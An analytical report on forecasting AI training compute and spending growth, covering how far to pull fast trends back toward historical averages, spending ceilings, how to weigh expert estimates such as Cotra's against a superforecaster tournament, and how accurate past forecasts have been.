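| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making over 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, as if from past dates. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and the model fit once they allowed for this.

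A forecast of solar panel prices based on 33 years of data had a wide distribution, even though solar's progress has been among the steadiest in technology. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, yet the model gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Two of their findings bear on *k*. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, although the difference could easily have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Forecasts also improved as more years of data went into the trend, up to the 16 years that most of the comparison covered.

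If the underlying rate never changes, there is even a simple formula for *k*. Suppose a forecaster has *N* years of data and singles out the last *n* as the recent trend. The average over all *N* years is then the best forecast, which is the same as pulling the recent trend towards the older average with

*k* = *n* ÷ *N*.

In 2022, the fast period in training compute covered about 12 of 70 years. That gives a *k* of 0.17 and a forecast of 0.25 OOM per year. But it is hard to believe that one constant rate produced both 0.18 OOM per year for six decades and 0.60 for the next twelve years. Many of the series in the cost data were only 15 or 20 years long, so they provide little evidence about changes of that size.

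### When will the fast trend end?

Countries' booms often end abruptly. Pritchett and Summers found that a fall in growth is more likely to be sudden and large than gradual and small. A forecaster can therefore ask how long the fast trend will last instead of how much to shrink it. If it lasts *R* more years and growth then drops straight to the historical average, the average over a longer horizon of *T* years has

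*k* = *R* ÷ *T*.

Setting *k* to 0.3 over ten years is thus equivalent to assuming that the fast trend will last three more years. The assumption is much easier to debate in this form, because plans and budgets for the next three years already exist.

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla used this approach in a 2022 projection for Epoch AI. They assumed that training compute would keep doubling every six months for a while, then slow to roughly the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years.

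They started by fitting the fast rate to AI models from after 2010. For the slow rate, they took the geometric mean of the rate fitted to older models and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. The older data were so sparse that the fit alone would have made Moore's law look more uncertain than they thought it was.

They then set out three scenarios for the changeover, based on how quickly computing would get cheaper:

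| Scenario | Time for cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra time from specialised chips | Fast trend lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very little | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

Each scenario represents a range of dates around the one shown, and the weights are the researchers' best guesses. If growth dropped abruptly on the dates shown, these weights would give an average *k* of 0.85 over ten years, 0.47 over twenty and 0.31 over thirty.

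The projection itself slows down gradually. The growth rate at time *t* is a weighted geometric mean of the two rates,

*g*(*t*) = *g*_fast^*w*(*t*) × *g*_slow^(1 − *w*(*t*)),

where the weight *w* starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. A geometric mean lies closer to the slow rate than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, 0.60 and 0.18 give 0.33 instead of 0.39.

Finally, the researchers simulated 10,000 paths. For each one, they drew a random changeover date and re-estimated both growth rates from a random resample of the data. In the median path, the largest training run used 10^28.7 arithmetic operations in 2030, 10^32.4 in 2040 and 10^35.3 in 2050. The range around the median in 2040 was more than five orders of magnitude wide.

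### A slip in the weight function

The description of the projection says that *w* equals one half at the changeover date. The printed formula is

*w*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² ÷ (2 (*R* − 2022)²)),

where *R* is now the calendar year of the changeover. At *t* = *R* the fraction is one half, so the weight is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. It doesn't fall to one half until 18% more time has passed, which is mid-2031 in the eight-year scenario instead of 2030.

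At the changeover date, this raises the growth rate from 0.33 to 0.37 OOM per year. The effect on later compute levels is larger because the extra growth accumulates. Compute ends up about 3.4 times as high as it would with a true half-weight in the eight-year scenario, and about six times as high in the twelve-year scenario. The eight-year difference is equivalent to about three years of growth at the slow rate.

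The printed function is closer than a true half-weight to what most readers would expect from the scenario names. If the fast trend ran at full speed for eight years and then stopped, it would add 3.4 orders of magnitude beyond the slow trend. The printed function adds 3.5, and a true half-weight would add 3.0.

These figures assume that each year's growth builds on the last. The printed formula for the paths, taken literally, instead applies the rate at date *t* to all the years since 2022. That would leave compute almost flat for much of the 2030s in the eight-year scenario, but the published medians rise by nearly four orders of magnitude in that decade, so the simulation can't have worked that way. It may not have used the printed weights exactly either. Even in the 2070s the medians grow by 0.25 orders of magnitude per year, noticeably faster than a 20-month doubling.

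The changeover dates matter more than any of this. Epoch AI called the results "projections, not predictions" and warned that Moore's law itself might break down in the next few decades.

### Ceilings

The best reason to expect a changeover is that the fast trend becomes too expensive to continue. Lohn and Musser extended a trend in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every four years, and compared the cost of a training run with a US economy growing 3% a year. Under these assumptions, the trend would become unaffordable before the end of the 2020s.

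This conclusion barely depends on how fast hardware improves. Costs rise by 0.99 orders of magnitude per year on the main assumption, by 1.06 if compute never gets cheaper, and by 0.91 if compute per dollar doubles every two years. The exact ceiling hardly matters either, since at that rate a ceiling ten times higher would be reached only one year later.

The starting trend matters much more. If compute doubles every six months instead of every 3.4, with the same hardware assumption, costs rise by 0.53 orders of magnitude per year, and closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes eleven years instead of six. The 3.4-month doubling was also already out of date. According to Lohn and Musser, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, which is a doubling about every five months. Doubling every 3.4 months would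 have produced an increase of about 300 million-fold.

The research centre CSET, which published Lohn and Musser's paper, lists cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties as obstacles. Cottier also used cost as the limit.

By 2026 the industry was close enough to some of these limits for forecasters to quantify them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. If that spending keeps growing at the recent 70% a year while GDP grows by 3%, its share of GDP will grow by about 0.22 OOM per year.

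Once spending can grow only as fast as GDP, computing capacity grows about as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI's figure for chip improvement is 0.17 OOM per year. Adding 0.01 for economic growth gives 0.18, which is a doubling every 20 months, the same as the historical average. This explains the historical average and gives a much stronger reason to expect growth to return to it.

The table applies this to the computing capacity bought each year, which has recently grown by 0.40 OOM per year. It assumes that spending grows by 70% a year until it reaches the ceiling and then grows with GDP.

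| Ceiling, share of US GDP | Years until spending reaches it | *k* over ten years | Average growth, OOM per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 170× |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 340× |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 670× |
| No ceiling | – | 1 | 0.40 | 10,000× |

Doubling the ceiling only doubles the ten-year forecast, so whether the world would spend 10% or 20% of US GDP on AI matters much less to the forecast than whether *k* is 0.3 or 0.7.

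Shortages of power and chips, and long construction times, could slow growth before a lack of money does. The Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity and permits among the constraints on building in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, assumes that large data centres take several years to build even when things go well. Long lead times keep companies from speeding up quickly, but they also make a sudden stop less likely in the next year or two, because so much capacity is already under construction.

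A company's plans can also supply a changeover date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They also assumed that AI progress slows in proportion to compute, which rules out AI speeding up its own research without more hardware. Under these assumptions, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

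Growth might also slow as an industry gets bigger, even if it reaches no specific limit. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected the chip maker Nvidia's revenue growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about 12 years. They would take 5 years with no slowdown, and 31 years if revenue rose by the same dollar amount each year. He chose 30% as a compromise between those two extremes, and argued that his conclusion depended only on there being some slowdown, not on that exact figure.

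### When the old average is the wrong reference

The main objection to pulling a fast trend back towards the historical average is that the average may reflect conditions that no longer hold. Before 2010, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to spend ten times more on a training run. Once they did, the earlier decades were almost no guide to how long the new trend would last. A forecast made in 2016 with a *k* of 0.3 would have been 0.31 OOM per year. If compute kept doubling every six months, that forecast was too low by a factor of nearly 1,000 after ten years. Training compute for leading language models has grown even faster since 2020.

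Ceilings can also be higher than they look. In March 2024, the US think tank CNAS (2024) argued that private companies could pay for training runs with about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without government money or a breakthrough in chip-making. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A ceiling set as a share of GDP also rises if AI makes GDP grow faster. Erdil expects this to happen eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy.

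This objection defeats any argument of the form "growth used to be slow, so it will be slow again". It is much weaker against the argument from ceilings, which doesn't rely on the old average. Under any regime, spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so the dispute is about when this limit will start to slow growth and how far AI can move it.

The objection also applies to the fast trend's defenders, who have to choose a reference class too, meaning the set of past cases from which to judge the present one. The choice can decide the answer:

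- Erdil compares AI with internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. That suggests a *k* of about 0.1.
- If AI is like a national economic boom, *k* over a decade is 0.3 to 0.44.
- If AI is like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, and its history begins in 2010, the fast trend is the historical average and there is nothing to pull it back towards.

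The internet is the closest of these in one respect, because its growth came from an investment boom. But it is a single case, chosen by someone who knew how it ended. The technology data cover many more cases, but they measure falling costs, and costs can keep falling without spending taking up a growing share of the economy. For spending on AI, I would therefore give most weight to the ceilings and use the other two mainly as a warning against a *k* close to 1 over a decade.

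### The price of computing

Even with the right reference class, "the historical average" may not be a single number. The price of computing has one of the longest records of any technology, and it gives very different rates depending on the window and the measure. These come from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) and AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017):

| Period and measure | Time for tenfold improvement | OOM per year | Growth over 20 years |
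|---|---|---|---|
| Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar | 5 years | 0.20 | 10,000× |
| Since the 1940s, arithmetic operations per second per dollar | 7.7 years | 0.13 | 400× |
| About 1990 to 2015, both measures | 4 years | 0.25 | 100,000× |
| 2011 to 2017, graphics chips | 10 to 16 years | 0.06 to 0.10 | 18× to 100× |

The rate has also risen and fallen before. AI Impacts cites estimates by the economist William Nordhaus that computing improved by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and by around 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over still longer periods find that improvement has sped up. If this acceleration continued, any long average would be too low.

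In 2017 the recent trend was slower than the historical average, so shrinkage would have raised the forecast. Pulling the trend of 0.08 towards the 25-year average of 0.25 with a *k* of 0.3 gives 0.20 OOM per year. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023 is 0.17, which is much closer to 0.20 than to 0.08. The chips and measures differ, so this is only modest support for pulling back, but it shows that the historical average can correct a slow trend as well as a fast one.

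The choice of window directly affects forecasts of AI computing capacity, because chip improvement determines how fast capacity grows once spending reaches its ceiling. If that ceiling is 10% of US GDP, the capacity bought each year grows over ten years by about 340-fold if chips improve by 0.17 orders of magnitude per year, about 42-fold at the 2011–2017 rate of 0.08, and about 2,100-fold at the 25-year rate of 0.25.

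## How much should a forecaster defer to experts?

Cottier put roughly 80% of the weight on Cotra's growth rate, a share he chose by intuition. He deferred to her by moving his estimate further towards hers than her stated arguments alone justified, because she held it. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several rules for deferring to experts, and they disagree mainly about what forecasters should do with their own reasoning once an expert has given a number.

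### Keeping two numbers

A forecaster's independent impression can draw on an expert's arguments, but not on the fact that the expert accepts them. The forecaster's all-things-considered view also takes that fact into account. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, asked a blog's readers to name the first kind of belief. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

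The two are not always easy to tell apart. When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that people state them separately, the economist Robin Hanson asked which one a fact he had looked up in an encyclopedia would belong to. Cottier's independent impression has a similar problem, because it relies on a spending ceiling he borrowed from Cotra.

Publishing both the initial and revised estimates helps readers avoid counting an opinion twice. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example in which Adam gives a claim 80% while Beatrice and Charlie each give it 40%, for an average of 53%. If Beatrice first moves halfway towards Adam and reports only her revised 60%, the average rises to 60% because Adam's opinion now gets half the weight instead of a third.

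The same thing can happen with training costs. Cottier's final rate of 0.195 OOM per year was already about two-thirds of the way from his independent impression of 0.29 to Cotra's rate of 0.15. Averaging 0.195 with 0.15 gives 0.17, which puts about 84% of the weight on Cotra's rate, though the forecaster may believe it is half. Averaging 0.29 with 0.15 weights the two equally and gives 0.22.

Deference can also make a whole group learn more slowly. In the forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one commenter simulated people taking turns to guess a cow's weight. Each guess combined the person's own observation with the average guess so far. If everyone gives that average a weighting of 80%, 100 people end up only about as accurate as five who guess independently. But anyone who cared only about their own accuracy did best by copying the average outright, unless the others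 were already giving it a weighting above about 78%.

The usual advice is therefore to report both the independent impression and the all-things-considered view, but to act on the all-things-considered view. A comment on the forum post *Independent impressions* argues for an exception when researchers choose projects. If they all act on the same consensus, too many may study the most likely scenario and neglect the rest.

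### Why agreement among copiers adds little

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that training costs will grow faster than 0.3 OOM per year over the next decade, then asks three experts who each have a 75% chance of being right. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so three of them give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If the second and third experts copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

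In practice the forecaster rarely knows who copied whom. Suppose each later expert copied the first with probability *c* and otherwise judged independently. After the first yes, each further yes multiplies the odds by

(*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*)) ÷ (*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that each later expert copied | Each further yes multiplies the odds by | Probability after 3 yeses | Probability after 10 yeses |
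|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 85% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.12 | 79% | 89% |
| 100% | 1 | 75% | 75% |

If each later expert has an 80% chance of copying the first, ten experts who agree are slightly weaker evidence than two who worked alone and agree, which would support a probability of 90%. But a later expert who says "no" after the first said "yes" can't have copied, so that answer still divides the odds by three. A forecaster should therefore pay particular attention to dissenters in a field where most people repeat one another, provided the dissenters are as competent as the rest.

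### Adopting the expert's number

The simplest rule is to adopt the expert's probability as your own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this treating an adviser as an "expert":

P(*H* | the adviser's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*.

The rule fails if you know something the adviser doesn't. If you have been secretly seeding the clouds, a weather forecaster's 5% chance of rain is too low, however good she is. Elga proposes treating her as a "guru", which means adopting the probability she would have if she knew what you know.

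Cotra expected a slowdown in 2025, but Cottier's uncorrected cost estimates, which she lacked, put it in mid-2027. A forecaster who deferred to her would have kept her slow growth rate but moved its starting date.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. For example, if a weather forecaster predicts a rain of eggplants, you should conclude that something is wrong with her. When an adviser is your equal, he argues for giving her view the same weight as yours. Otherwise you could decide you were the better judge just by counting your disagreements and assuming she made most of the mistakes.

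In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider how to defer to experts who are unsure whether they deserve it. You can't adopt all of such an expert's probabilities without contradiction, because you would have to be certain that she is the expert and also share her doubt about it. Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to someone if you would rather make any decision using her opinions than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

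This kind of deference can be limited to one subject. You may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out your old bananas. You can also defer to an expert without adopting her numbers. The post *Local Trust* describes an adviser who is somewhat overconfident when she says 75% but would still make better decisions than you. Similarly, a forecaster might prefer Cotra's growth rate to his own and still think a blend of the two would be more accurate than either.

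### Weighing it as evidence

The forum post *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* describes the Bayesian view that another person's probability is one more piece of evidence. The forecaster then has to judge how likely the expert would have been to give this number if the truth were different.

A forecaster can test any weight chosen for the experts' growth estimate by comparing it with the one given by a rule Bates and Granger suggested. If the errors in the experts' estimate and the forecaster's own are independent, the forecaster should weight each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its average squared error.

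The 90% interval of Cottier's mixture of trends implies a typical error of about 0.13 OOM per year. He put 81% of the weight on Cotra's estimate, which amounts to assuming that her growth rate would typically be off by only 0.06 OOM per year, or a factor of four over ten years. That seems optimistic for any forecast of a young industry's spending. If her typical error was as large as the mixture's, her estimate should have had half the weight.

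### Letting it replace your reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further, arguing that an authority's belief gives you a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in *Epistemic Authority*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). You still have your old reasons, but you don't weigh them against the authority's. You would have the same reason to follow the authority if she believed the opposite. Elga's eggplant example is a direct objection to this.

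*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) sets out the main argument for replacing your own judgment with an expert's, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are. If you give her verdict only some extra weight, you will sometimes overrule her, and in those cases you keep your own higher error rate, so you can match her accuracy only by always following her.

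Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green 75% of the time, so they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

Lackey objects that if believers should replace their own reasons with an authority's, it would be rational for cult members to believe their cult's teachings, since they sincerely judge their leaders to be reliable. Believers would also be unable to reject outrageous claims. If a pastor whom you regard as a moral authority says that women are morally inferior to men, all your evidence to the contrary stops counting. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers whose testimony you weigh with everything else. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, she rejects both a general policy of adding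 an authority's reasons to your own and a general policy of replacing your own reasons with the authority's.

Raz's argument is weaker for growth rates than for yes-or-no verdicts. It depends on the assumptions that a forecaster has no other relevant information and must side with one person or the other. With a growth rate, the forecaster can move part of the way toward the expert's estimate, and even a less accurate estimate improves the average if its errors differ enough from the expert's. Adopting the expert's estimate outright makes sense when the forecaster's errors are far larger than the expert's or mostly repeat them.

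### The debate about modesty

Lewis defends a strong form of deference that he calls epistemic modesty. He argues that on almost every question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge. If the others are specialists, he would give yours almost no weight, because it adds almost no information once you have theirs.

Lewis argues that people who reject an expert consensus have to show that they would do better than the experts. Many of them point to the experts' biases or bad predictions, but this isn't enough. For example, even if economists have a poor forecasting record, that doesn't show that an amateur with no record would forecast better.

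In the forum discussion, Lewis summarised the opposing view as two claims. The first is that in many fields the supposed experts do badly enough for a careful outsider to beat them. The second, which is harder to defend, is that outsiders can reliably tell which fields these are. Critics of modesty pointed to the successes of Yudkowsky and his circle, while Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else, but neither side had a scored list of predictions.

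Modesty is also hard in practice because the forecaster has to decide who the experts are. Lewis notes that in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the Manhattan Project's physicists knew better. The forecaster can judge experts partly by the quality of their arguments. *How modest should you be*, a reply to Lewis, points out that someone who has used homeopathic arguments deserves less trust on whether sleeping pills work.

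### Cotra against the tournament

For AI spending, the experts might be AI researchers, chip analysts or people with a good record of forecasting in general. Hadshar compared two of these groups, using the inputs to Cotra's 2020 model of transformative AI, some of which Cotra updated in 2022, and forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. About 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

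These forecasts are now dated. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but considers her central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. The comparison is still useful because both sides published their numbers and reasons.

| Input | Cotra | Tournament median | Hadshar's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | close to Cotra's |
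| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $650 million (2025) |
| Time for spending on it to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 3 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 2.3 years |
| Chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2050, in Cotra's model | 46% | 20% | 53% |

Cotra reached $1 billion by assuming spending would keep doubling about every six months until 2025. She thought companies were excited enough about AI to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run before it earned much.

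Cotra based her 2040 estimate on what a company could afford. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as high. One of them could borrow against its market value to put hundreds of billions into a project that promised transformative AI. She guessed that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computing for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years is 0.133 OOM per year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", which explains part of the confusion over whether her rate was 0.15 or 0.12.

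Her hardware forecast relied more on judgement. Progress had slowed between 2008 and 2018, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. She expected a one-off sixfold gain from chips specialised for AI and further gains from new technologies such as optical computing. She considered this her least robust forecast and wrote that "talking to a hardware expert could easily change my mind". She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the chip industry's own forecasts.

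Many of the superforecasters started from current training costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years and that companies were cutting budgets. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on the price of computing. Many had relied on the same outdated Wikipedia article, so their agreement was only weak evidence that they were right.

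The two sides also answered somewhat different questions. Cotra's $1 billion estimate was for a year later, and at her growth rate spending quadruples in a year. She also expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased model costing two to eight times as much as the largest published one. The tournament's question covered unreleased models too, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their explanations. Adjusting for both differences would raise the tournament's $35 million to between $280 million and $1.1 billion. Much of the apparent 29-fold disagreement may therefore come from the different years and from whether people counted unreleased models, although the first adjustment assumes the fast growth that the forecasters doubted.

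### Hadshar's choices as rules for deference

Hadshar's $650 million is the midpoint between Cotra's forecast of $1 billion and her conservative estimate of $300 million, a choice Hadshar called somewhat arbitrary. It effectively uses one expert's forecast, adjusted downward, and gives the tournament no weight. The geometric midpoint between Cotra's forecast and the tournament's would have been $187 million. Cotra had said in 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before, so asking her for a new figure would have been better than taking a midpoint.

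Lengthening the doubling time to three years was a better kind of adjustment, because Hadshar gave reasons that others can check. She doubted that companies would see such a clear prize, and she regarded the Manhattan and Apollo projects, on which Cotra had based her long-run ceiling, as upper bounds. But she also thought $1 billion was too high for 2025, which supports a shorter doubling time, because spending that starts lower has to grow faster to reach $100 billion in 2040. Starting from $650 million, it would have to double every 2.1 years. To keep three years, Hadshar would have had to defend a run of about $21 billion in 2040, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

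She gave the tournament almost no weight on spending, because its short-run forecasts had already failed. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run of 2023 was $60 million, well above the tournament's $35 million forecast for the end of 2024. Discounting the tournament's growth rate was reasonable too. A wrong starting level doesn't by itself refute a growth rate, but the same method produced both, and the 8.4-year doubling time implies that the largest run would still cost only about $300 million in 2050. Giving the tournament a 10% weight would have lowered her growth rate only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.094 OOM per year.

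Hadshar expected the superforecasters to be closer than Cotra on algorithms, the input Cotra had studied least. Judging each input separately is a sound rule, and it lets a forecaster defer to someone on one subject without deferring on the others. Hadshar disclosed that she had worked with the institute behind the tournament, but that connection is unlikely to explain her choices, since she mostly sided against its forecasters.

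### What to check before deferring

Hadshar's comparison suggests five questions about any expert estimate:

- Did the expert answer your question? Differences in dates, definitions and units are the cheapest thing to check, and correcting them can remove much of a disagreement.
- Does the expert know about this particular quantity? As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes, Cotra spent most of her time on how much compute transformative AI would need, and relatively little on prices and spending.
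- How have the expert's earlier forecasts of it turned out? A miss matters most when the same method produced the number you want to use.
- Where did the estimate come from? Two experts who used the same article or the same model should share one vote.
- What does the expert sell, own or campaign for? An interest doesn't make a number wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

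### Two cases from 2026

Europe 2031 takes its forecast of the world's AI computing capacity largely from another group, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, that group expected 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 extends the forecast by a year but lowers it to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, in line with the group's forthcoming work. It projects that a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips will slow annual growth from about 2.2× now to 1.25× by 2031.

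Deferring on the world total is sensible here, because Europe 2031 is mainly about Europe's share of it. It argues for a more ambitious European computing policy, but that argument depends much more on the share than on the total. Still, anyone collecting forecasts should count the two groups as one source for the total, and outsiders can't check work that hasn't been published yet.

Europe 2031 also made a partly independent check. Starting from an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, it calculated that the world's lithography machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts by 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, just above the forecast. The result depends heavily on that assumed share, because the forecast requires 43% to 48% of the capacity and would exceed the limit if AI got only 40%.

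Patel also co-wrote *Datacenters 2027*, so a forecaster who consults both publications hears from him twice. In the dispute described earlier, SemiAnalysis forecast 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027 and Brad Gerstner guessed about 25, or 42% less. Ontiveros and colleagues have since raised their figure to 50. They cite construction sites and almost $1 trillion in binding data-centre leases signed this year.

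SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and a dramatic number helps advertise it. Gerstner's firm, Altimeter, invests in technology companies. If it holds shares that benefit from the AI boom, his low guess goes against its interests, which makes the guess slightly more credible. But he offered no evidence, while SemiAnalysis identified 40 campuses that together nearly reach his total.

SemiAnalysis has far more relevant knowledge than Gerstner, so an equal-weight average of their estimates, about 37 gigawatts, would give Gerstner's hunch too much influence. The firm's track record is harder to judge, because it says it has correctly warned of many delays but chose those examples itself. Compared with SemiAnalysis's new figure of 50 gigawatts, Gerstner's guess implies that half of the capacity due in 2027 will open late or not at all. A forecaster could test this by checking what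 share of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 opened on time, then applying the same percentage shortfall to the 50 gigawatts.

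## How accurate and well calibrated have such forecasts been?

A growth forecast can be wrong about the starting level, the growth rate or its own uncertainty. The most convenient way to measure a miss is in orders of magnitude (OOMs), as log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome). Forecasting $100 million for a training run that costs $200 million is an error of −0.30, and so is forecasting $100 billion for one that costs $200 billion. If the starting level was right, dividing the error by the number of years gives the error in the growth rate, in OOMs per year. If it was wrong, it can offset an error in the growth rate or cause a miss even when the rate was right.

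The simplest test of stated uncertainty is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. A reliable test needs many forecasts. Someone whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get five out of five about one time in six, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get eight or fewer out of ten about one time in four. Coverage also ignores width, so a forecaster can reach 90% by giving nine intervals that are far too wide and one that is far too narrow. The logarithmic score penalizes the overly wide intervals because they put little probability density on the value that occurred.

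These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but outcomes within a single boom are linked. If investment in AI surges, chip sales, data-centre construction, training costs and company revenues will all exceed expectations. In the extreme case, where the errors always move in step, a calibrated forecaster's ten 90% intervals all contain the outcome 90% of the time and all miss it 10% of the time. Ten misses are then little more evidence of poor calibration than one. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between errors, ten forecasts provide only as much information about a forecaster's average error as 1.8 independent ones.

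### Energy costs

Forecasts are easier to judge in energy than in AI, because old forecasts exist from both experts and models, and the outcomes are known. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, studied six energy technologies that had both expert predictions and observed costs. They made probabilistic forecasts starting from various past years and compared them with costs in 2019.

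The models used two rules. Moore's law here means that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law means that it falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules give the same forecast when production grows steadily, but Wright's law predicts faster progress when production speeds up. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year when production doubles every two years, and by 20% a year when it doubles every year.

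The models' ranges were better than the experts' at capturing the actual 2019 costs, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030, in which the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. This looks like overconfidence, because less accurate forecasters ought to give wider ranges.

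Meng and colleagues think all the methods missed in the same direction because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent tests. The team itself warned that it had studied one period and a set of correlated technologies, in a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

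The study also supports recent trends less than it may seem to, because Wright's and Moore's laws extend a technology's established rate of progress, not just the rate of its latest and fastest few years. The forecasts that beat the experts were therefore closer to what this report calls a historical average.

### The 3.4-month doubling

Extrapolating the most famous recent trend in AI would have greatly overestimated growth. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. This was a measurement, not a formal forecast, but if the trend had continued, compute for the largest training runs would have grown about 700 million-fold from May 2018 to September 2026.

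Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute would have grown about 190,000-fold over the same eight years. The 2018 trend is therefore too high by a factor of nearly 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude in total and 0.43 per year. Even at 5-fold a year, the current rate for leading language models, the 2018 trend is too high by a factor of about 1,000.

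The longer trend held up much better. Epoch AI's fit to data from 2010 to May 2024 gave 4.1× a year, and adding more than two years of newer data has barely changed it. The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks, because about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models.

A 2022 projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla also remains plausible. Its median for the largest training run in 2030 was 10^28.7 operations. The highest estimate for a run so far is about 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. To reach the median, compute would have to grow by roughly 0.5 OOM per year, somewhat less than the long-run rate of 0.63.

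### What did the largest training runs cost?

To score the forecasts of training costs, we need outcomes measured with Cottier's method, which counts only the cost of hardware and assumes it runs at 35% of its peak speed for two years.

If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's B200 chips, the run used up $630 million worth of them. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and costs about $37,000, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At 35% of peak speed, one chip performs 5.5 × 10²² operations in two years. The run took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to using up 17,000 chips.

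The $630 million estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Training on older H100 chips would have cost about $1.1 billion, while using less precise 8-bit arithmetic could have cut the cost to about $315 million. A rival may also have spent more on a model whose compute nobody has estimated.

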